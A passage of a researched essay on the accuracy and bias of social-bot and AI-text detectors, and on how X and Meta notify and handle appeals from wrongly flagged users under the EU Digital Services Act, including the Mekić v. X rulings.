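These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect accuracy that many detectors achieve on standard datasets. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), by Hays, Schutzman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers an explanation. The researchers trained decision trees that classify an account after at most four yes-or-no questions, and compared them with the best published detectors on widely used sets of labelled Twitter accounts.

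On one popular dataset, a single question correctly classified accounts as bot or human 98% of the time, within two percentage points of a deep neural network. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human examples came from an earlier project on natural disasters. On another dataset, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best detector. The people who built that dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

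Complex detectors still did clearly better on a few datasets, by as much as 22 points on one. But a detector that has learned to look for earthquakes has learned how the data was collected, which won't help it on other data. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on all the datasets except one, then trying it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the ten datasets, and between 0.77 and 0.84 on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

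The experiment was harsh in that the classifier was given at most four numbers for each account: how many followers it had, how many accounts it followed, how many tweets it had posted and how many lists it was on. Botometer uses far more information, and its developers had already tried to make it work better on unfamiliar accounts. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) tested Botometer's fourth version on six datasets that were mostly new to it. On average it caught 84% of the bots, up from 42% for the previous version, and precision rose from 52% to 64%.

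The new version improved mainly at catching bots. On a combined test set of 9,432 bots and 8,862 people, it caught 86% of the bots, and 70% of the accounts it flagged were bots, the same share as before. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 39% of the people. The test accounts were difficult and some of the labels may be wrong, so the rate for ordinary users could be much lower. But if those error rates held on a platform with 5% bots, only about one flagged account in ten would be a bot.

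### The developers' reply

Botometer's developers accept many of the limitations but reject the conclusion that the tool is useless. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues warn that an account's score can change as it posts, and that researchers should be careful with cut-offs. In their example, with a cut-off of 0.5, tweets about two cryptocurrencies came from likely bots more often than tweets about Apple shares did, but at 0.7 the order reversed.

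They advise researchers to compare the whole distribution of scores between groups of accounts. Researchers who need a cut-off should label some accounts by hand to choose one, or at least repeat the analysis with several. Following this advice in the German party study would probably have revealed the problem. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser doubt that comparing distributions is safe either, because groups made up entirely of people produced differently shaped distributions. The advice is also of little use for enforcement, because a platform needs a cut-off to decide whether to restrict each account.

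Yang and colleagues also accuse some critics of cherry-picking small groups with high error rates. This is a reasonable objection to the lists of Nobel laureates and journalists, but not to samples of every 1,500th or 2,500th flagged account. The developers ask critics to share their labelled accounts so that others can improve the tools, and Gallwitz and Kreil published their lists.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a broader reply in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. The group included two of Botometer's developers, as well as researchers who had built some of the datasets that Hays and colleagues criticised. They agree that bot detection is "nowhere near being a solved problem" and that no single detector can catch every type of bot. But they argue that the datasets' peculiarities are largely unavoidable, because bots under one operator resemble each other and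 nobody can draw a representative sample of bots that are still hidden.

This explains oddities among the bots well, but not those among the human accounts, such as the earthquake tweets, which came from how researchers had chosen the accounts. It also does not make a detector trained on such data any more reliable for the people it flags.

The reply is strongest against Gallwitz and Kreil's claim that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues point to cases in which platforms removed malicious accounts that researchers had found, and others in which later removals largely matched the researchers' findings. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected small samples from two debates, which can show that most flags in those debates were wrong but can't show that malicious bots don't exist. A tool that helps expose real campaigns can still mislabel many people.

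Some recent research still treats Botometer's output as reliable. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, follows earlier work in calling the tool a "well-validated foundation". *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) classified 48.5% of the users it studied as bots. It acknowledges, citing Gallwitz and Kreil, that the common cut-off at the middle of the scale raises the risk of false positives.

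### Who is more likely to be flagged

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups, though there is little direct evidence of this for bot detectors that judge whole accounts. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that most detectors were designed for English and for Twitter, and that many models for other languages still rely on classifiers trained on English. Katyal warns that false positives can fall disproportionately on people who don't speak English and on users of minority dialects. He advises operators to monitor errors by group where they can, and to have people review the results instead of letting a classifier enforce the rules by itself.

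Researchers have measured more of these differences in tools for detecting AI-written text. The best-known study, from 2023, ran seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of them as AI-generated, while such mistakes were rare for native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of 16 systems in which essays by learners of English were more likely to be labelled machine-written. It also cites a 2025 audit of four detectors on 1,992 everyday texts. Openly available detectors mistook up to 78% of the human texts for AI writing. When the auditors allowed a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still detect AI text.

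The plagiarism-detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most social media posts are shorter than that, so a similar gap could affect them. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI text. It explains that such mistakes are hard to contest because an AI-text detector gives only a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied passage.

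The groups most affected by these errors can be unexpected, and they differ between detectors. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark of bias in these detectors, used only texts written by people. One detector recognised between 3% and 45% of the texts as human across the demographic and political categories, but did substantially better on Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Another detector, Desklib, performed well across demographic groups. A platform therefore cannot assume that its own detector shares a bias found in another.

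Most of these tests used essays and other longer texts, and platforms can combine text scores with many other signals. The tests give good reason to suspect that non-native speakers lose accounts more often, but they don't measure how often they do.

### When the bots run on language models

Better-disguised bots can make a flag less reliable even if the detector flags no more people than before. Wang and colleagues report that older detectors perform noticeably worse against bots that run on language models. Suppose the detector in the first example now catches only 50% of bots. With a base rate of 5%, it flags 25,000 bots and the same 19,000 people, and its precision drops from 71% to 57%. If the platform lowers the cut-off to catch the bots it misses, it will also flag more people.

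The usual benchmarks may not reveal this decline, because a random split of one old dataset cannot show how a detector performs when the bots or the setting change. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends training a detector on data from past elections and testing it on current debate, or training it on X and testing it on Mastodon, a decentralised network.

Manual checks are also becoming harder. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes a five-day experiment in which people tried to spot bots that adapted by trial and error. Participants who used Twitter reached an F1 score of about 0.50, and those who didn't reached 0.35, though this difference could be due to chance. Native English speakers did significantly better than others, which is a reason for platforms to match reviewers to the language of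 the accounts they judge.

People can also fail to recognise human writing. In a Japanese survey cited by *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, participants identified human-written text correctly only 31.5% of the time, while a statistical analysis of style was right 99.8% of the time on the same material. Results vary a lot with experimental design. Gallwitz and Kreil could often confirm a person's identity through an employer's website or a professional profile, and they examined accounts from a time when convincing automated conversation was rare. A reviewer who sees only a few recent posts has much less evidence.

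### What the tests can show about platforms

All the account-level tests above examined tools that outsiders built for Twitter, so their error rates cannot be applied to the private systems of Meta, TikTok or X. Platforms can use login records, device data and other information that Botometer never had. They can also choose a stricter cut-off than researchers do, or ask for more evidence before suspending anyone. Their systems could be much more accurate.

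Platforms also operate on a much larger scale. On a platform with a billion human users, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag a million people. Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are. The weaknesses they found in academic datasets could also affect a platform's own training data, for instance if its examples of humans are mostly well-known or long-established accounts, but outsiders cannot check this.

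Researchers have also lost much of the access that made the older studies possible. The DSA requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as far more limited than earlier access, with opaque and strict application reviews. Even full access to public posts would not show which accounts a platform's own detector had flagged. To repeat Gallwitz and Kreil's check on a platform's system, researchers would need a random sample of the accounts it flagged, including those that never appealed.

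## Penalties, notice and reasons

How much a wrongly flagged person knows depends on the penalty. A suspended user finds out at the next login. A user whose replies no longer appear under other people's posts sees a normal screen. They get fewer responses, but that could also be because people were less interested in the replies.

### From a challenge to a suspension

The mildest penalty that X, formerly Twitter, describes on its help pages is a challenge, which locks an account until its owner confirms a phone number or email address. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, a locked account is left out of follower counts, and its likes and reposts aren't counted, until the owner responds. X also says it may apply controls to an account while it confirms that a human runs it. The owner can usually end a lock within minutes, unless the phone number or email address on file is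 out of date.

In read-only mode, a user temporarily can't post, repost or like, but can still read posts and send messages to followers. X can also limit the reach of a single post. It may drop the post from search results and recommended timelines, rank it lower among replies, or leave it visible only on the author's profile. Since April 2023, X has labelled some of these posts to tell the author and readers about the limit, and the author can appeal.

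The labels do not seem to cover spam. X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 lists the policies that lead to a label: hateful conduct, abuse and harassment, civic integrity, and violent content. X says in *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* that posts may also fail to appear because its systems identified them as spam, and that this happens "outside of enforcement actions". By that description X has not penalised the author, so there is no decision to appeal, but X invites people to report the problem. X also says it collapses replies it considers low in quality, though readers who look for them can still open them.

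Permanent suspension is X's most severe penalty. X removes the account from view and bars its owner from opening another. X says that it tells the owner which policy they broke and which content broke it, and that the owner can appeal.

| Penalty | How the person finds out | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge or lock | A prompt at login | The owner completes the check |
| Read-only mode | Posting fails | X restores posting |
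| Labelled limit on a post | A label on the post | The author appeals |
| Reply hidden as probable spam | By checking how the thread looks to others | X's help page describes no appeal |
| Account hidden from search and recommendations | Other users notice, or views drop | X lifts the restriction, perhaps without saying so |
| Suspension | A notice and loss of access | The owner appeals, or X corrects its own mistake |

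X can reverse all of these, but restoring a hidden reply two days later is too late for the conversation. A hidden reply does much less harm than a lost account, so a platform can reasonably hide replies on weaker evidence. It will then make more mistakes and hear about fewer of them, because the people affected rarely know their replies were hidden.

### X's purges and the March filter fault

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced stronger detection of automation. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported his warning that X could suspend accounts operated without a human tapping on the screen, along with any associated accounts. By 12 March people were complaining on Reddit and X that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors", although they said they had done little more than scroll, like and repost. The notices listed offences such as "indiscriminate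 following" but gave no details of whom the person had followed or when. Some users said X rejected their appeals within seconds.

Two days later, PiunikaWeb added Bier's explanation: for about 12 hours, a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts, and X had since reinstated 99% of them.

The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of accounts affected. If the bug hit 100,000 accounts, 1,000 people were still locked out. The 12 hours refer to how long the filter malfunctioned, but many people spent days or weeks appealing, according to a later PiunikaWeb article. The bug also doesn't explain every complaint, since one user said an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months.

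The mass reinstatement could help people who had never appealed, which is an advantage of a company looking for its own errors. But the notices had accused these users of specific misconduct, and nothing in them would have helped a user, or a reviewer reading an appeal, recognise a software fault.

In April, Bier said that X was suspending about 208 bot accounts a minute, or roughly 300,000 a day. According to Ngugi (2026), in *X Is Fighting AI Bots, but Real Users Are Getting Caught Too*, X says it removed about 1.7 million bot accounts between January and early September. At the April rate, that would take less than six days, so either the rate was a short burst or the two figures measure different things. PiunikaWeb, citing the Guardian, reports that British MPs heard a far larger figure of around 800 million suspensions for platform manipulation and spam in one 12-month period. None of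 these figures shows how many suspensions were mistakes.

In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes a post in which Bier objected to using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop". Ngugi reports that most of the accounts were trying to build an audience, not push political messages. Cryptocurrency accounts had commonly posted generic replies to earn tokens, and these replies fell sharply after the removals. The drop suggests that many of the removed accounts were automated, but it can't show how many were not.

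Ngugi describes a case in which Bier gave something closer to an error rate. A post by the investor and essayist Paul Graham drew 59 replies, and X hid 34 of them as possible spam. Bier looked into it and said that 95% of the hidden replies came from language-model bots. That works out at 32 replies from bots and two others, presumably from people.

X judged its own filter to be about 95% precise, but the filter hid a larger share of the human replies to Graham than that figure might suggest. X left 25 replies visible. If people wrote all of those, X hid two of 27 human replies, a false-positive rate of about 7%. If bots wrote some of them, the rate was higher. One post is a tiny sample, and Bier thought Graham was an unusually easy target because language models imitate his style so well. Whoever wrote the two hidden human replies would have had little reason to suspect that Graham's readers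 had to look for them to see them.

### What Article 17 requires

In the European Union, X would have to explain its decision to many of these people. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, stops payments, or suspends a service or an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must send the statement by the date the restriction begins, if it has the user's electronic contact details.

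In the statement, the platform must tell the user what it has done and, where appropriate, where the restriction applies and for how long. It must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision and, where relevant, say whether somebody reported the content or the platform acted on its own initiative. It must also identify the law or contract term, explain why the content breaches it, and describe how to seek redress, including through the complaint system that Article 20 requires. All of this must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must enable the user to use those remedies effectively.

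Platforms must also disclose any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision. But a platform could meet this duty with one standard sentence, without naming the signal, the score or the cut-off. The duty to give facts and circumstances is more useful to somebody flagged as a bot, who can check and dispute a statement such as "You followed 400 accounts between 2 and 3 p.m. on Tuesday."

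Article 17 fits penalties for behaviour less neatly than penalties for content. It covers restrictions that a platform imposes because of information the user provided. According to Meta's second explanation, the No Kings page was suspended because a tool was reading too fast, and reading does not provide information in the ordinary sense. A platform could argue that the article doesn't cover such a suspension, although that reading of its opening words would exclude many of the account suspensions the article expressly lists. X's description of spam filtering as something other than enforcement could support a similar argument.

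### The exception for spam

Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", a phrase the DSA does not define. Recital 55, in the explanatory text before the articles, describes this as content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, in particular through inauthentic use such as bots or fake accounts.

The recital mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading the content, which must still be deceptive, high in volume and commercial, so it does not exempt bots in general. Recitals also help courts interpret the articles but cannot add exceptions to them. An AI swarm's arguments about an election are not commercial, so its accounts would get a statement of reasons like any others. This is awkward for a platform fighting political manipulation, but it also means that the organisers of a march keep their right to notice when a detector mistakes them for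 a swarm.

People who sell things are more exposed. If a potter posts the same link to her shop in 40 groups in one hour, her posts are commercial and arguably high in volume, but they deceive nobody, so the platform still owes her reasons. A spam filter based on repetition and links cannot easily distinguish her from a seller of fake watches. The owners of the accounts that X removed in July often wanted money, but the accounts' replies were bland compliments. The text does not settle whether a commercial motive makes a compliment commercial content.

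The exception depends on what the content actually is, so a person wrongly classed as a commercial spam bot keeps the legal right to a statement of reasons. They may still never receive one, because the platform that made the mistake also decides whether to send the notice. The exception does not extend to Article 20, so they can complain if they learn of the restriction some other way. A suspended user will find out and mainly loses the explanation, but someone whose posts have been hidden from search without notice may never learn of it and so never appeal.

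A large number of decisions could depend on how platforms read these words. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), three legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, added up the Dutch figures in X's transparency report for October 2024 to March 2025. They counted about 4.53 million actions under X's terms of service, of which about 4.42 million (97%) were automated actions against platform manipulation and spam. That category is much wider than deceptive commercial content, and the totals do not show how many of the account holders X notified.

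### Mekić v. X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, took X to court over a restriction it had never told him about. On 11 October 2023 he posted a quotation criticising European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material, with a link to a news article. X's software flagged the Dutch word for child pornography and restricted his whole account. His name no longer came up when other users tried to mention him, his posts disappeared from search, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing his posts in their timelines.

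Other users told Mekić that they couldn't find him. He wrote to X on 13 October and received a standard acknowledgement two days later. On 16 October X reviewed the post, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In January 2024, after he had sued, he learned which post had led to the restriction. X had misjudged a post rather than mistaken Mekić for a bot, but it would have the same duties to give notice and reasons to a person whose posts it hid because it took them for a bot's.

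Mekić brought two cases without a lawyer. In the small-claims case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber. X relied on terms that let it suspend paid services at any time and for any reason, and the judge found those terms unfair to consumers.

X also argued that Article 17 covers limits on specific posts, whereas it had restricted an entire account. The judge answered that hiding an account also hides its posts. X pointed to three messages as its statement of reasons. The judge found no proof that one of them had reached Mekić, and found all three inadequate. In the October 2023 acknowledgement, X did not even tell him that it had restricted him, and in the January 2024 letter, it did not explain how to challenge the decision. X also cited the enormous number of posts on its platform, but the judge replied that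 the DSA requires more of large platforms.

The judge concluded that X had breached Article 17 but refused to declare this formally, since Mekić by then knew the reasons and had claimed no harm. On this logic, a platform that stays silent until somebody sues can avoid a declaration by explaining itself during the case. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, mistakenly writes that the court declared a violation of Article 17. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, calls the judgment the first on shadow banning and Article 17, to his knowledge, and the first award of damages under the DSA. But the damages, $1.87 in subscription fees, were for breach of contract. A stronger order, concerning Article 12 of the DSA, required X to give Mekić a working point of contact within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

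The other case was about data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and for an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. X had responded to Mekić's request by pointing him to parts of its privacy policy. On 4 July the Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that this broke the law, because those parts described how X might process data in general and did not let him check what it had done with his. According to Out-Law News, the court ordered X to disclose the factors in the automated decision, any reputation scores and labels, and his entries in Guano, X's internal log of actions taken on an account. The penalty for not complying was €4,000 a day. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent reached a similar result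 against Meta, which had also failed to explain the automated decision behind a shadow ban.

X handed over heavily redacted Guano notes and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, mostly in Mekić's favour. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how the judges read the unredacted notes and considered X's objections section by section. X could not explain why showing Mekić the labels on his own posts would help anyone evade its systems. The spam-filter labels were few and partly out of date, and X had not shown that disclosing them created a concrete risk. The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. Exact times would reveal how fast the systems respond, which bots could exploit, and the court considered the date enough for Mekić's purposes.

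Claudia van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice and security, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She also described the ruling as an application of existing law to one set of facts. It took Mekić two and a half years to get the ruling, which concerned a restriction that lasted five days. Meanwhile, the Dutch consumer and market regulator turned down his request for enforcement. Two members of parliament said this was partly because he was already suing.

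### Secrecy and its alternatives

A platform that tells everybody why it flagged them also tells the operators of malicious agents what to change. The risk is greatest with coordination detection. An operator who loses 400 accounts at once may not know whether shared links, posting times or a common device exposed them, and would have much less to guess if the notice named the clue. At the appeal hearing in September 2025, X similarly argued that if Mekić won, attackers could file access requests of their own, compare X's Guano notes with the flagged posts and work out what the system looks for.

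Irion and colleagues, who wrote an unpaid opinion for the appeal and sided with Mekić, gave several answers. Guano records results, such as the type of flag and penalty, but not the logic that produced them. Reconstructing that logic from the results would take repeated, large-scale analysis. X may also check the identity of a person requesting data if it has reason to doubt it, which should deter people who run accounts under false names. Attackers can already see whether a post has disappeared or an account no longer comes up in search.

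Some of these answers are weaker against AI swarms than against individual spammers, because swarms are good at repeated analysis on a large scale. But the last answer is stronger. Suppose a platform suspends any account that makes more than a certain number of requests an hour, and the limit is somewhere between 1 and 1,000. An operator can test one account at the midpoint, see whether it is suspended, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten accounts are enough to find the limit without reading any notices. A person with one account learns only that it has been suspended. Keeping such a simple rule secret therefore harms honest users more than it hinders a well-equipped attacker.

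X has not always been secretive either. In July 2026 it posted live updates for 24 hours on how chatbot spam was changing and how the company was responding (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*).

Platforms could give reasons by category, such as automated liking or coordinated link sharing, without disclosing their cut-offs or how they weight signals. The suspension notices of March 2026 show that a category alone is not enough. An innocent person accused of "indiscriminate following" cannot tell which actions to explain, and the Amsterdam court had already rejected one of X's messages to Mekić as far too general. Adding dates and the person's own actions would make the notice more useful. Three people who had shared the same petition could then explain that they all got it from the same email. The platform would not have to reveal which other accounts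 it had compared them with, or how similar they had to be.

The underlying evidence could instead go to an independent reviewer. Irion and colleagues note that a company worried about its secrets can submit the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court of Appeal's reading of the Guano notes shows that this can work. When the court compared X's claims about risk with the actual entries, it rejected most of the general ones but accepted the specific claim about exact times. But the user cannot correct a mistake in evidence that only the reviewer sees. If the notes recorded a burst of activity at 3 a.m., the reviewer would have to think to ask whether the user was travelling. Judges also cannot read the notes for 4.4 million spam actions in six months, so the method would need faster reviewers or a way to choose cases.

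Platforms could also give fuller reasons later. Irion and colleagues observe that detection methods change constantly and that data can go out of date within months. They use this to argue that disclosure carries little risk, but it also supports releasing details after a delay, when attackers can do less with them. A user could then find out whether an old flag was wrong and ask the platform to delete it from their record. Delayed reasons would not help somebody who needs the account this week. Under Article 17, they could only add to the first explanation, which is due by the day the restriction starts.

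## Appeals to the platform and what their outcomes show

Someone who learns of a restriction usually has to appeal first to the platform that imposed it. An internal appeal can restore an account within hours, but the platform is reviewing its own decision, and it controls what the user can submit and how much of the evidence the user sees.

### The right to complain under Article 20

In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act sets minimum standards for these appeals, which it calls complaints. A user can complain electronically and free of charge about any restriction listed in Article 17. People who reported content as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The right to complain lasts at least six months from the day the platform informs the user of its decision. When a platform hides an account without telling its owner, as X did to Mekić, the six months don't begin.

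The complaint system must be easy to use and let people submit precise and well-supported complaints. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. One such ground is that the user's conduct does not warrant the penalty, which is particularly useful to people flagged as bots. For example, a charity whose scheduling software set off a detector could admit that software sent the posts and argue that the posts deceived nobody.

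Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no deadline in days. The platform must give reasons for its decision on a complaint and tell the user about outside dispute settlement. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision, and it can't be made solely by automated means. The ban on fully automated decisions applies only to complaints, so a platform can still suspend an account with no human involved.

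The words "not solely" leave open how much a person has to do. If software recommends a rejection and an employee approves it in five seconds, the platform could argue that it has complied. The DSA's recitals support a stricter reading, because they say that complaint systems should be subject to human review where platforms use automation. An employee who can't see the evidence or reject the recommendation can do little to review the decision.

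The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to run an accessible complaints procedure. Users can complain if a platform suspends them for content it considers illegal, and in some cases about automated detection. But platforms usually remove suspected bots for breaking the platform's terms, and the Act's duties on such bans apply only to the largest services. The Act has no equivalent of Article 20's bar on solely automated decisions.

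A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to let users appeal content removals and to decide those appeals within 14 days, not counting weekends. The industry challenged the law, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

### What users can put in an appeal

Some appeals go wrong before anybody considers them. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the case of Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May 2026 he found that Meta had disabled his Facebook account. It had also disabled the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment-hire service for queer and trans artists, because they were linked to his Facebook account. Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, a message told him that Meta was checking his documents, although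 he had not sent any.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). For example, somebody trying to recover a Facebook page could not attach documents to prove that it was theirs. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, a Commission official described how hard it was to appeal when Meta blocked a page, and officials said they had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms.

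On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has to add a text box where users can explain their complaint, and let them attach up to three files.

It is less clear who will read the files. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that documents online censorship. She wants Meta to say who will check the evidence and what part automation will play, and the Commission to press for firm deadlines for lifting wrongful bans (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). Her organisation recorded more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. People who contact such a group are not a representative sample, so these numbers don't measure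 how often appeals to Meta fail.

The Commission has closed this part of its case, but told Ströbele Romero that this does not mean it found Meta's reporting system fully compliant. In early December it had no open proceedings on content moderation or appeals at Meta, though it could start new ones. National regulators can also act. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, most commonly about restrictions without proper reasons. It has opened 26 proceedings, several of them about reasons and internal complaint handling, Notebookcheck reports.

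Three days after accepting Meta's commitments, the European Commission preliminarily found that the company had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, partly because it lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted them in bulk. The finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). This gives Meta a strong reason to flag more accounts, and the commitments on appeals do not limit how many of those flags may be wrong.

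### Who decides Meta's appeals

In July 2026 The New York Times reported on people who had lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts. One was Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business and had nearly a million followers. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her case. In March Meta told Hanson that it had flagged her accounts for deletion because she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review.

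Constantin describes the refusal as automated, though we can't tell from the week's wait whether a person looked at the case. A platform in the EU may refuse a second internal review, as long as it tells the user about outside dispute settlement. The threat to delete her information is harder to reconcile with Article 20. If a platform erases an account's contents soon after the ban, a user who complains successfully in the fifth month may get back an empty account.

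Meta has described people's role in appeals in different ways. In its March post, Meta (2026) said that AI systems would take over more enforcement from outside contractors over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed existing methods, but promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* goes further, saying that expert teams make the final decision on those appeals. But ETCentric's *Meta Combines Facebook, Instagram Support into Single Hub* quotes an earlier Meta post that mentioned "AI assistance for eligible cases" in the appeals process.

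All three statements could be true if software sorts the appeals and people decide the ones that reach them. It would then matter how many appeals reach a person. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight when it reviews an appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also judges it.

Some appeals end quickly. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on Canadian news reports, describes how Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not allow another appeal. She then paid $14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription, expecting human support, but a chatbot closed her ticket. Ault suspects that somebody tried to hack her account, but Meta has not said which rule it thinks she broke.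 The speed of the decision suggests that it was automated but does not prove it. Article 20 does not protect users in Canada.

The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, did reach a person at Meta after buying the same kind of subscription. That person couldn't help, and Meta permanently disabled the account a few months after first taking it down, according to Ströbele Romero.

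More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, Constantin reports. One petition, *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, also asks the company to return people's messages, photos and business assets. The signatures show widespread discontent, but not how many bans were wrongful. Meta's Oversight Board has also raised "due process concerns" about account bans, Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

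Human review can fail as well. Slashdot quotes an August 2025 BBC report about a man banned from Instagram. The BBC understood that a human moderator double-checked his case in June and concluded that he had broken a policy. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and said he had done nothing wrong.

### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts rejected the idea that AI moderates worse than people. According to Constantin, he said Meta's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had raised.

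Taken at face value, the first figure means that the new tools make 87 mistakes for every 100 that staff would make. Nobody can work out how many people this affects without knowing how often staff are wrong. It is also unclear from Roberts's reported statement whether the comparison covered account bans, and how Meta identified mistakes. In its March post, Meta said that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI had cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Results can differ greatly between tasks, so neither figure can be applied to bot detection.

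The point about older tools is a reasonable defence of the new ones, but it does not explain why appeals against the older tools' mistakes failed.

Even if the new tools are more accurate overall, they may be worse at judging appeals. Appeal reviewers mostly see people a detector has already ruled against, so they need to be good at spotting that detector's mistakes. Suppose 100 wrongly banned people appeal. A human reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time, regardless of what the detector concluded, would restore 85 of them. A model that is wrong only 13% of the time across all cases could restore far fewer if it was trained on the same data as the detector and misjudges many of the same people, and would restore none if it misjudges all of them.

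A human reviewer can also lose this advantage, for instance if the platform shows them only the detector's score. The text box and attachments that Meta must add could give any reviewer, human or AI, evidence that the detector never had. Attackers can use them too, since an AI agent can write a plausible explanation and forge a supporting document. They can also target the support tools themselves. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin.

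### What the reversal figures count

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) contains the largest published count of appeals. Over two years, users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The platforms reviewed their own decisions, so the 30% includes no default decisions, which are made only when a platform fails to give an outside reviewer the material.

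The Commission presents the reversals as a success for the DSA. The law has probably led to more of them, but large platforms accepted appeals before it applied, so they would have reversed some of these decisions anyway.

The total works out at about 226,000 appeals a day across all the platforms. If each took two minutes to review, about 940 human reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day could handle them. At ten minutes each, it would take about 4,700. That is a large workforce, but a possible one for an industry of this size. Operators of malicious agents could increase the workload considerably by automating their appeals.

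The Commission's announcement does not give separate figures for account suspensions, spam or fake accounts. The 30% figure also covers disputes about nudity, insults, copyright and everything else that platforms moderate, so a person flagged as a bot cannot use it to estimate how likely their appeal is to succeed. Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, the grounds for them, the median time to a decision and the number of reversals, but it doesn't require a breakdown by detector.

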